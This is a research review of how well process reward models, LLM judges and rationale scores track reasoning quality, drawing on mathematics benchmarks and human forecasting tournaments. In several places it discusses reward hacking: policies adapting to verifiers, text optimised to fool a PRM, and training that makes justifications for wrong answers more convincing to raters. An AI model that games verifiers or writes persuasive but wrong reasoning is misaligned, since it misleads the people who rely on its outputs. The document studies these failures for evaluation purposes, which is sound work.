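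Choosing between outcomes and a verifier's grades is therefore largely a choice between noise and bias. Outcomes are noisy, but under a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, such as the Brier score, the noise averages out over many questions. A verifier's grades are steadier from the start, but if it overrates detailed plans, grading more of them won't reduce that error. A moderately good verifier may well be the better guide when only a handful of outcomes are available. It seems very unlikely to be better once there are thousands, except for locating the step that went wrong.

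### When a reasoning score is a good guide

A reasoning score can help only if the traces differ in ways that bear on the outcome and the verifier responds to those differences. If every trace rests on the same unknown figure, the verifier has no such differences to detect. When success requires several things to go right, the score also has to fall as the number of requirements grows.

To help choose between answers, a score has to track quality among answers to the same question. Suppose half the questions are easy, with traces that score 0.9 and forecasts that are right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, with traces that score 0.5 and forecasts that are right 30% of the time. The correlation between score and success over all the questions is about 0.6, but the score can't help choose between two answers to one question because both always score the same. The score also has to track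 quality among the highest-scoring answers, because best-of-N selection picks those.

The hardest requirement comes from training, where the score has to keep tracking quality after the policy has adapted to it. The answers the adapted policy will produce don't exist when the developer first tests the verifier, so a correlation measured before training can't show whether the score will track their quality. The developer has to compare scores with outcomes again as training proceeds.

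## Tests with planted errors: whether verifiers notice bad logic

A reasoning score should fall when the reasoning gets worse and stay the same when only the wording changes. To test this, researchers take a finished trace, make one change to it, and have the verifier score both versions:

ΔR = score of the edited trace − score of the original trace

ΔR, the change in the verifier's score after an edit, should stay near 0 if the edit changes only the style and fall well below 0 if it breaks the logic. The two versions differ only in the edit, so the edit must have caused any change in the score. That would be unclear with traces from two different models, which would differ in length, method and skill. The researcher only has to know which version is worse, so the test doesn't require an outcome.

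### Eight edits to the same solutions

Tiwari and colleagues ran this test on two open PRMs with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, edited mathematics solutions in eight ways, producing thousands of pairs. It also checked that each style edit left the mathematics unchanged and that each logic edit contained the intended fault. The researchers inspected pairs by hand if the score had changed by more than 0.5. Only GPT-4o checked the rest, which would probably include any logic edits that failed to break the reasoning.

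Four of the edits change the style. They rephrase a step, make it wordier, make it more concise, or reorder it, for example by giving a total before the numbers that add up to it. The other four affect the logic or the question:

- An unrelated question replaces the original one.
- The numbers in the question change but the solution stays the same, so that a man who lives 8 miles from work gets a solution that has him walking 3.
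- The solution gains an invented assumption, for example that two numbers are both greater than 20.
- The question disappears and the PRM sees only the solution.

The table gives the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| More concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
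| Reordered | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Invented assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Style made almost no difference. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that these PRMs largely lack the preference for length that researchers found in earlier reward models.

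The logic edits had larger but very uneven effects. Adding an invented assumption lowered a solution's score by 0.78 points with the Qwen PRM but only 0.15 with the Skywork PRM. Part of this gap may arise because the two scores measure different things. The Qwen PRM is meant to react to any wrong step, while the Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success. A small drop is therefore reasonable for the Skywork PRM if no later step uses the assumption, because the answer may still be correct.

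That explanation doesn't work for the changed numbers. A solution that uses 3 miles when the question gives 8 will almost certainly reach a wrong answer, so its estimated chance of success should be close to zero. The Skywork PRM's score fell by 0.45 on average, but the starting scores aren't in the table, so we can't tell how close to zero it ended up. A fall from 0.5 to 0.05 would be nearly ideal, but a fall from 0.95 would leave the score at 0.5, which is far too high.

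The averages also don't show how the score changes were distributed. For invented assumptions, the Qwen PRM's changes clustered at −1 and near 0. If every score had fallen by exactly 1 or not at all, a mean change of −0.78 would mean that the PRM detected 78% of the assumptions and missed the rest.

The text of *Reward Under Attack* sometimes contradicts this table. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises unrelated questions, with score changes peaking at about −0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely fails to. In the table, however, the Qwen PRM's scores fall more on average. The table gives the Skywork changes a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so by Cantelli's inequality at most 15% of the scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The text and the table therefore can't both be right. The Qwen PRM also misses invented assumptions according to a figure caption, but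 the table contradicts this. We can safely conclude that both PRMs miss some serious faults, but we can't tell which is worse at spotting an unrelated question.

### Fluency or consistency

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. The style edits can't support this, because GPT-4o's rewrites are about as fluent as the originals. A pure fluency detector would score both versions the same, and so would a perfect verifier. The logic edits are more informative, since they leave the text fluent and a pure fluency detector would ignore them. The Qwen PRM took off 0.78 and 0.85 points for two of them, so the phrase doesn't fit it. It fits the Skywork PRM somewhat better. (The phrase also rests on training runs in which PRM scores rose while accuracy stayed near zero.)

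A proper test would include correct reasoning in clumsy prose, which none of the eight edits produces. In controlled experiments for *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found that fluency and factual accuracy both strongly affected LLM judges' verdicts. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that only looked good misled them too.

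"Consistency detector" may be a better description of PRMs. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed different parts of the input and measured how much the score changed. Removing the question generally changed it least, removing the later steps often changed it more, and removing everything except the final answer changed it most. They also used the reward models to choose among several solutions to each problem, with the question shown, removed or swapped for an unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

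| Reward model | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B (best of 16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B (best of 16) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-based PRM (best of 8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama-based outcome reward model (best of 8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

These reward models clearly use the question when they have it. Removing it reduced the gain from selection by 0.2 to 3.0 points. Xu and colleagues describe this effect as minor, but the full gain was only 2.1 to 10.4 points, so removing the question eliminated between 7% and 29% of it. Substituting an unrelated question eliminated at least half of the gain, and with the Llama-based models the result was worse than with no selection at all.

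The "not causality" in the title therefore seems too strong. A solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions it relies on, so a verifier can reconstruct much of a missing question and still check the arithmetic. It can't check whether the solution misread the question, but a human marker without the exam paper couldn't either.

In both studies, changing a few numbers in the question affected scores more than replacing the whole question, even though an unrelated question is a greater mismatch. Perhaps these models compare numbers when the question and solution share a structure, and otherwise judge the solution mostly on its own, but in either case they are checking for consistency.

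### Errors that models make themselves

Planted errors include only those a researcher thought of. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that a model made on its own while solving a problem. The model wrote down the constraints 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4, which look like ordinary ranges with the signs swapped, but no number can satisfy either one. A PRM still gave the step 0.973, and the system went on to a wrong answer. Song and colleagues attribute the high score to features like step length and stock phrases, which often occur in highly rated training examples whether or not the logic is right. This single hand-picked case shows that such scores occur, but not how often they do.

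*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the frequencies and is the benchmark from which Tiwari and colleagues took their solutions. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. They didn't judge later steps, because readers disagree about whether a step that follows properly from a wrong value is itself wrong. The team kept a solution only if three out of at most five annotators agreed, and dropped about 30%, so the hardest cases to judge are probably missing.

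The annotations give a strong reason to grade reasoning, because they show faulty steps in solutions that an outcome check would have passed. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% for school arithmetic (GSM8K), 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

Verifiers have become much better at finding these errors since 2024. The table gives their F1 scores, where higher is better.

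| Verifier | School arithmetic | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| GPRM, 14B | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini as a judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

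The figures for the two Qwen PRMs come from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that a Qwen PRM did best in its comparison, and attributes this to the model's large supply of step labels. The Skywork PRM that barely reacted to invented assumptions is also poor at finding natural errors in hard problems.

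Unlike most PRMs, the newest one in the table, GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), also sees the steps after the one it is scoring. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that without the later steps, the verifier correctly located only 49.2% of first errors and blamed the wrong step in another 37.6% of cases. Adding the later steps cut the share of cases where it blamed the wrong step to 15.7%. Reasoning models often try an idea, drop it and recover, and the abandoned idea looks like an error to a verifier that can't see the recovery.

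OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, has the highest score in GPRM's comparison, published in November 2026. But the comparison leaves out the general models of 2025 and 2026, so the best current judges may well score higher.

High scores on ProcessBench don't carry over to harder material. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 responses. On the same task of finding the first error, the 72B Qwen PRM dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and the Skywork 7B PRM scored 8.4. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 verifiers, at 69.7. Some of the drop reflects stricter marking, because steps that were true but poorly justified counted as wrong.

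The weak verifiers erred by passing nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an identity held in general but proved it for only one input, and an open model acting as the judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap. When labelling individual steps, gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored 74.6 when it reasoned at length and 61.5 when it reasoned briefly. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgements barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

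### Longer traces and other subjects

Mathematics remains the best-studied subject by far, but the reasoning behind a forecast or a business plan looks more like a medical or legal argument. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic reviewing, labelled for violations of six principles, including logical correctness, factual consistency and groundedness. Leading LLM judges struggled to identify subtle reasoning errors in long contexts. A judge that searched over several turns before deciding did better than judges that answered in one go. Zhao and colleagues note that human annotators can also miss subtle flaws in long chains of reasoning, which limits any benchmark that treats human labels as the truth.

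AI agents complete tasks in several steps, and their traces are also hard to grade. In a comparison in *GPRM*, GPT-4.1 located the earliest wrong step in 28% of failed agent runs when simply asked to. The 14B version of GPRM located it in 54%, without training on agents. This is encouraging for verifiers that learned from mathematics, but the model still missed the first error almost half the time.

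### Whether a written justification helps a rater

A rater who reads the reasoning behind an answer may find an error or be persuaded to accept a wrong answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured which happens in *Justified or Just Convincing?* by asking 19 undergraduates and three small LLMs whether answers to 40 competition problems were right. The raters always saw the question and answer, but only sometimes saw the model's justification.

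| Raters | Answer only | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs, answering at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| LLMs, after brief reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Undergraduates | 83.6% | 80.9% |

When LLMs answer immediately, justifications appear to help them a lot, but the baseline is artificially low because Zhu and colleagues chose problems that quick LLM judgements would get right about half the time. Letting the model write its own short scratchpad helped just as much as the justification, which suggests that the LLMs mainly lacked a chance to work the problem out.

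The undergraduates did slightly worse with justifications. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, for 152 judgements per condition, so the difference is about four judgements. Its standard error is more than four percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. The experiment gives no sign that justifications helped these students, but it isn't good evidence that justifications harmed them.

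The rest of the study is more worrying for anyone who trains on reasoning scores. To measure how useful a model's justifications are, Zhu and colleagues sort its answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether raters judged it correctly without the justification. They then average the raters' accuracy across the groups once the justification is available:

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

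A rater who accepts everything gets 0.5 on this measure, however good the model is. Across five benchmarks, models with higher accuracy tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of these models' wrong answers. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a strong model's remaining errors are on hard questions.

That can't be the whole explanation, since a similar fall appeared within a single model during training. Tulu3.1-8B is an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each training stage. One stage trains it to produce responses that people or other models prefer. Zhu and colleagues tested wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted when they saw no justification. Raters who saw the justification recognized 71.7% of these answers as wrong before this stage, but only 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made even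 the justifications for wrong answers more fluent, which removed clues that the answers were wrong.

Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help raters, but two methods that added information did. For math problems, the rewritten justification drew on a comparison with the model's other attempts, which exposed contradictions. For factual questions, it included the results of an outside fact-check.

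Style also affects LLM judges more than it affected the PRMs in the editing test. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a model pad the worse of two answers. A small judge was consistent in 74% of its verdicts when it answered directly and in 83% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also raised its accuracy on ordinary mathematics and coding comparisons from 77% to 96%. Judges that reason before grading are now common, so results from judges that answer directly probably overstate the problem.

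### Errors that nobody can plant

Planted errors are often cruder than natural ones. An impossible condition inserted into a finished solution clashes with the text around it, while a model that makes its own mistake tends to build on it, so the later steps fit. Pandit and colleagues warn that injected errors may not represent the ones models make. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM whose ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to only 19.2 after training on 20,000 synthetic examples of symbolic reasoning. The switch from symbolic puzzles to mathematics accounts for some of the low score. But finding the error was difficult even on the synthetic traces, where Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but identified the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the traces.

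The editing test also can't measure how often a verifier will be wrong in practice, because the researcher decides which faults to plant and how many. GPT-4o made its edits without trying to raise the score, and text optimised against a particular PRM can fool that PRM more thoroughly than these edits can.

Forecasts pose a more basic problem, because a test with a planted error works only if the researcher knows which version is worse. Suppose a researcher changes the effect of the heat in the detailed heatwave plan from 18 units to 6 wherever it appears, so that the forecast drops from 118 to 106. Before the heatwave, nobody knew which version was worse. Both are fluent and consistent, so a verifier that gives both full marks has missed no error of logic.

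## Human forecasts: explanations compared with what happened

We can learn which of two consistent forecasts is better only by waiting for the event. In forecasting tournaments, thousands of people give probabilities for world events, many add a few sentences of explanation, and the organisers score every forecast once they know the outcome. Karvetski and colleagues used one such tournament for what is probably the largest direct comparison so far between graded explanations and outcomes.

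The tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran from 2011 to 2015 and was sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The data come from the winning team, whose forecasters submitted 424,764 explanations, or rationales. Many were stock phrases from a menu, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words. In one, a forecaster gives a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea will resume before 2014, because time is running out and Kim has not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

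A Brier score by itself would favour people who pick easy questions, so the researchers compared each forecast with the crowd's:

accuracy = (c − o)² − (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast and o the outcome, as in the Brier score, and c is the crowd's forecast, the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. A positive result means that the forecaster beat the crowd. Of the forecasts, 43% did better than the crowd, 48% did worse and the rest tied. Comparing forecasters with the crowd removes much of the difference between easy and hard questions. Without this comparison, a rationale score could look useful just because people write tidier rationales for easy questions.

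### Sixty patterns and one score

Karvetski and colleagues described sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. Statistical reasoning, for example, means using past data and base rates, and simplification bias means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. The researchers recorded in advance whether they expected each pattern to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.

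GPT-4o then received each question, forecast and rationale, but not the outcome. It scored every pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for incomplete or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. Scoring the whole collection cost about $400. The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, which left fifty.

These scores depend on GPT-4o being given all the patterns together. When the researchers had it score 500 rationales one pattern at a time, it found clear evidence in 473 of them that the forecaster had made an error in turning the rationale into a probability. This was one of the ten patterns they had dropped for being too rare. Short rubrics for LLM judges may have the same problem, since a judge checking for a single fault may find it in almost every response.

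To turn fifty scores into one, the researchers used LASSO, a form of linear regression. It predicts the accuracy y of each forecast from its pattern scores x, and picks the weights β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σₖ βₖxᵢₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets the weights of patterns that add little to exactly zero. A larger λ removes more patterns. The researchers split the questions into five groups and scored each group with weights fitted on the other four, so that no weights were tested on the questions they came from. They also fitted a separate model for forecasters, using each person's average pattern scores and accuracy over a season.

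Outcomes therefore affect the final score. GPT-4o graded the patterns without them, but the regression used them to decide how much each pattern should count and in which direction. A judge without past results would have to guess these weights. In this respect, the combined score is closer to an outcome reward model than to a pure reasoning verifier, such as a judge with a hand-written rubric. The study shows how much information about accuracy a reader can extract from rationales after learning from thousands of past results.

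### The patterns that helped and hurt

The table gives some of the larger weights. Each is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so weights can be compared only within a column.

| Pattern | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and rationale align | +0.023 | +0.046 |
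| Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Agrees with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Considers the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Causal reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Simplification bias | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Forecast and rationale misalign | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Ignores past cases ("inside view") | 0 | −0.027 |

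Taken individually, 21 of the 23 patterns that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts did so in the direction the researchers had predicted. For the accuracy of forecasters, it was 34 of 36. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when their reasoning was concrete and fact-based, and less accurate when it relied on gut feeling or vague generalities. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%. The small negative weight on causal reasoning is consistent with the finding from the conjunction experiments that a causal story can make an event seem more likely than it is, but the weight is too small to be much evidence by itself.

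The sizes of the weights would have been much harder to guess. Extreme confidence, which means saying that an event will or will not happen or is nearly certain, counts heavily against a forecast, but the similar pattern of calling the outcome inevitable or impossible counts in its favour. A person writing a rubric would probably have penalised both. Regression can produce opposite signs like these when two patterns overlap, because one weight corrects for the other.

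The largest positive weight is on what is essentially a consistency score, for which GPT-4o checked whether the rationale and the forecast favoured the same outcome and expressed similar uncertainty. This kind of check couldn't separate the two heatwave plans, because both were consistent. In the tournament, nearly every rationale matched its forecast to some degree, so the score mainly identified the exceptions. Someone who argues that an event is unlikely and then enters 70% has probably been careless, and careless forecasts tend to be bad.

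GPT-4o needed the probability to judge this, and seeing it may have affected other scores too. A forecast of 98% signals extreme confidence whatever the rationale says, and the Brier score penalizes such forecasts heavily when they are wrong. Some of the success of GPT-4o's score may therefore come from the probability rather than the reasoning. It isn't clear how much, because all the alternative prompts that Karvetski and colleagues tested include the forecast.

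### How well the score tracked accuracy

The combined score produced the correlations mentioned earlier, 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. Older methods of text analysis, which mostly count words or phrases, reached 0.06 and 0.39 on the same rationales. One earlier study using such methods, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), found that forecasters whose justifications contained a higher proportion of uncertain statements tended to be more accurate.

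A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, but luck affects single outcomes so much that nothing else predicted them well either. When the researchers used one season to predict the next, a person's past accuracy correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts, slightly less than the rationale score's 0.16. Over a whole season, much of the luck cancels out, and the correlations with new accuracy rose to 0.70 for past accuracy and 0.55 for the rationale score. A track record is therefore the better guide to a forecaster's overall accuracy, but it isn't available for newcomers.

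Averaging is one reason the correlation is higher for forecasters than for single forecasts. Another is that the season measure covers every day a question was open, so it rewards people who revise their forecasts as news comes in, while the measure for single forecasts covers only the first attempt. People who write careful first rationales may also be more likely to come back and update. If so, some of the 0.51 reflects their diligence rather than the quality of their written reasoning.

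### Human readers and long explanations

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a separate platform read selected rationales as tips and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. They used a checklist from the team's training course, which included looking for comparable past cases and considering who holds power. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings on 5,190 rationales with the GPT-4o score, whose weights were fitted only on the three earlier seasons. The correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts was 0.07 for the average human rating and 0.23 for the GPT-4o score. When calculated per forecaster, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, but with only 141 forecasters, this smaller gap could be due to chance.

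The comparison gave GPT-4o an advantage over the human readers. The raters never saw the probability, so they couldn't judge whether it matched the rationale, and nobody adjusted the human ratings based on earlier outcomes. The result shows that a fitted score beat an unfitted one, and the gap would probably shrink if the human ratings had the same advantages.

The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating but at −0.03 with its accuracy. When the researchers put length and all fifty patterns into one regression, length had the largest weight in predicting the ratings. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting accuracy but almost none in predicting the ratings. The raters generally liked the right things, such as facts and concrete detail, but misjudged how much each one mattered.

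Disagreement among the raters can't explain the low correlation. Two raters' scores for the same rationales correlated at only 0.33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of those ratings has a reliability of about 0.85. As a group, the raters had a fairly stable view of what a useful rationale looks like, but that view had little to do with whether the forecast was accurate.

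Across the whole tournament, the length of a rationale had almost no correlation with the accuracy of that single forecast, but forecasters who wrote longer rationales tended to be more accurate over a season, with a correlation of 0.24. This resembles the earlier example of causal Goodhart, in which careful people write more and also forecast better.

The same tip system recorded whether readers changed their own forecasts, which gives another way to test the ratings. In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) measured how often a tip led readers to update their forecasts and how often those updates improved accuracy.

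| | Tip's rating | How often readers updated | Whether updates improved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the tip's length | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with the tip's rating | – | 0.45 | 0.01 |

Readers were more likely to update their forecasts after tips that people rated highly, but these updates were no more likely to be improvements. The last column is noisy because for many tips it is based on a single update. It still contains some signal, since a model that Schwartz and colleagues trained on the wording of the tips predicted improvement with a correlation of 0.21 on tips with more than three updates. Quotations and numbers were more typical of tips that persuaded readers than of tips that improved their forecasts. Tips that led to better forecasts used more adverbs and more conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas", which may suggest that the writer was weighing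 competing considerations.

### Events that GPT-4o might have remembered

All the tournament's questions closed years before October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data end. Those data may well have included the fact that the talks with North Korea did not resume. If so, that could have led GPT-4o to find more bias in a rationale that predicted talks than in one that didn't, even though no one gave it the outcome.

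To test this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to a forecasting study whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025, too late for GPT-4o to have learned the outcomes in training. The study had different forecasters and questions. It also asked for ranges of values instead of probabilities, so the researchers adapted five pattern descriptions and measured accuracy by a forecast's rank among all forecasts on the same question. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.16 across 42,809 single forecasts and 0.46 across 2,221 forecasters.

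These figures are close to the original 0.19 and 0.51, so memory can't be the main source of the result. It may still have contributed a little, because the two studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused the small drop. The new study also had only 24 questions, so its thousands of forecasts depend on few outcomes, and the correlations are less certain than the sample sizes suggest.

Human ratings did much better here than in the tournament, where they hardly worked at all. Participants rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, and their average ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.16. GPT-4o still correlated better with the accuracy of forecasters, at 0.46 against 0.33. Length was the strongest single correlate of the human ratings, at 0.53. Ratings can evidently be useful despite a preference for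 long rationales, and on single forecasts a reader can do about as well as a score with weights fitted to outcomes. The difference from the tournament result remains unexplained.

### Bad explanations stand out more than good ones

A correlation doesn't show where in the range a score is informative, so Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales, and separately the forecasters, by score into nine equal groups. Among single forecasts in the tournament, average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third lowest, then hardly changed. The average over all forecasts was also about −0.04, so even the top group can have been only slightly more accurate than average.

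The table shows how much accuracy improved from the lowest group to the highest within each third of the range. The tournament and the 2025 study measured accuracy on different scales, so the figures are best compared along a row.

| Score | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tournament, single forecasts | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, tournament, forecasters | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
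| GPT-4o, 2025, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, 2025, forecasters | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Human ratings, 2025, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Part of this asymmetry comes from how the tournament study measured accuracy. If p is the true probability of an event, the expected result of the comparison with the crowd is

(c − p)² − (f − p)²

If the true probability is 5% and the crowd says 10%, a perfect forecaster beats the crowd's score by only 0.0025 on average, while someone who says 60% does worse than the crowd by 0.30. When the crowd is already good, forecasters have far more room to do worse than to do better, so any useful score will mostly serve to identify bad forecasts.

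That can't be the whole explanation. The 2025 study ranked forecasts against one another, which leaves as much room at the top as at the bottom, yet the GPT-4o score was most informative at the bottom. A more general reason may be that a rationale can reveal carelessness or overconfidence, but forecasting well takes more than avoiding those faults. The better of two careful forecasts may simply rest on a more accurate estimate, which nobody can recognise before the event. However, the human ratings from 2025 keep rising across the whole range, so the text must contain some signs of a good forecast that the GPT-4o score doesn't capture.

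Suppose a manager receives a memo from an analyst with no track record. A very low score would be a good reason to discount the memo's forecast or ask for more work, but a very high score would be little reason to prefer it to another competent memo.

The researchers also tested whether the score could improve a crowd's forecast. They kept only the ten or twenty forecasts with the best rationales out of the first thirty on each question. This barely helped, especially when they took the median, which already limits the influence of the wild forecasts that the score is good at detecting. Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy, or by the average quality of their rationales over the season, worked better.

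### Writers who know the criteria

The tournament's forecasters wrote their rationales before GPT-4o existed, so they couldn't have tailored them to it, and they knew nothing of the sixty patterns. The correlations might not hold if forecasters did know the patterns. Several would be easy to fake. A writer can remove signs of extreme confidence by replacing "will" with "is likely to", and can make a rationale match any forecast by choosing the number first and writing the argument afterwards.

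An experiment within the tournament shows that rationales can score higher without the forecasts being more accurate. The organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on probability, which taught them to use comparable past cases and avoid common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who had no training. After allowing for length, the trained group's rationales scored higher on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and use of facts. Yet the groups' average accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 with training and −0.13 without, on a scale where 0 is the average forecaster.

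The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and in one of the three seasons the trained forecasters did noticeably better, though this too could be chance. These forecasters had honestly learned to reason in the recommended way, rather than trying to game a score, and it showed in their writing. If honest effort can raise some of the markers without a clear gain in accuracy, a writer who is rewarded for the markers themselves could probably raise them much further.

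All these rationales came from people, many of whom wrote in a hurry or relied on gut feeling. Language models usually give facts, consider both sides and reach a conclusion that matches their argument, whether or not the forecast is good. Most model rationales would probably score in the upper part of the range, where the GPT-4o score did little to distinguish better forecasts from worse ones.

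## Forecast plans graded inside an AI forecasting system

A reasoning score can also affect a forecast before anyone sees it, by helping a system of AI agents decide which plan to keep. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in unusual detail, including the wording of the verifier's instructions. The team, mostly at Google, wanted a benchmark for the reasoning behind numerical forecasts. No answer key exists for that reasoning, so they had AI agents write one for ten data sets, on subjects including solar power, pasta sales, taxi trips and the shares of Amazon and Apple.

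### From events to numbers

All the agents run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. They take each stretch of past data through the same steps:

1. A search agent lists real events, such as holidays, storms and earnings reports, from both the past data and the period to be forecast.
2. A reasoning agent drafts a plan and states its assumptions. The search agent looks these up and marks each one right, wrong or unverifiable.
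3. The reasoning agent writes several final plans (five in the published example). Each describes the trend, the weekly pattern and the effects of events, with rough sizes such as a rise of 10 to 15 units.
4. A forecasting agent turns each plan into numbers without seeing the outcome.
5. The system compares each forecast with what happened and calculates its MASE, where a value below 1 beats the naive method. A verifier grades the plan and forecast from 1 to 5, and the system picks the best candidate on both measures.
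6. If the best forecast fails to beat the naive method, the verifier writes advice and the loop starts again, up to three times in all. Finally, another agent condenses the best plan into a summary.

A plan enters the benchmark only if it has a grade of at least 4 and a MASE below 1. This rule removed 84% of the 103,660 candidate plans.

The forecasting agent never sees the outcome, but step 5 needs it, so the loop can run only on past data. Ahamed and colleagues deliberately included the search for future events, arguing that without it the reference plans would have to attribute the effects of real events to noise. When the search agent marks an assumption wrong, the reasoning agent has to rewrite the plan "as if it were correct all along", so the finished plans don't record how the agents reached them.

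### A verifier that knows the error

The verifier's instructions say that it doesn't have the true values, but they include the MASE. They tie each grade to a MASE range: below 0.5 for a 5, 0.5 to 1.0 for a 4, 1.0 to 1.5 for a 3, 1.5 to 2.0 for a 2, and above 2.0 for a 1. The grade is also supposed to reflect the plan's quality and how well the plan matches the forecast.

Ahamed and colleagues found that plans with higher grades had lower errors, and concluded that the verifier is well calibrated and reliably indicates forecast quality in use. But a program that ignored the plans and looked up the grade for each MASE would produce the same pattern, and no MASE would be available in real use.

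One published example contains all five plans for Apple's shares in November 1983:

| Plan | MASE | Grade for that MASE | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (selected) | 0.106 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.859 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.807 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.776 | 4 | 5 |

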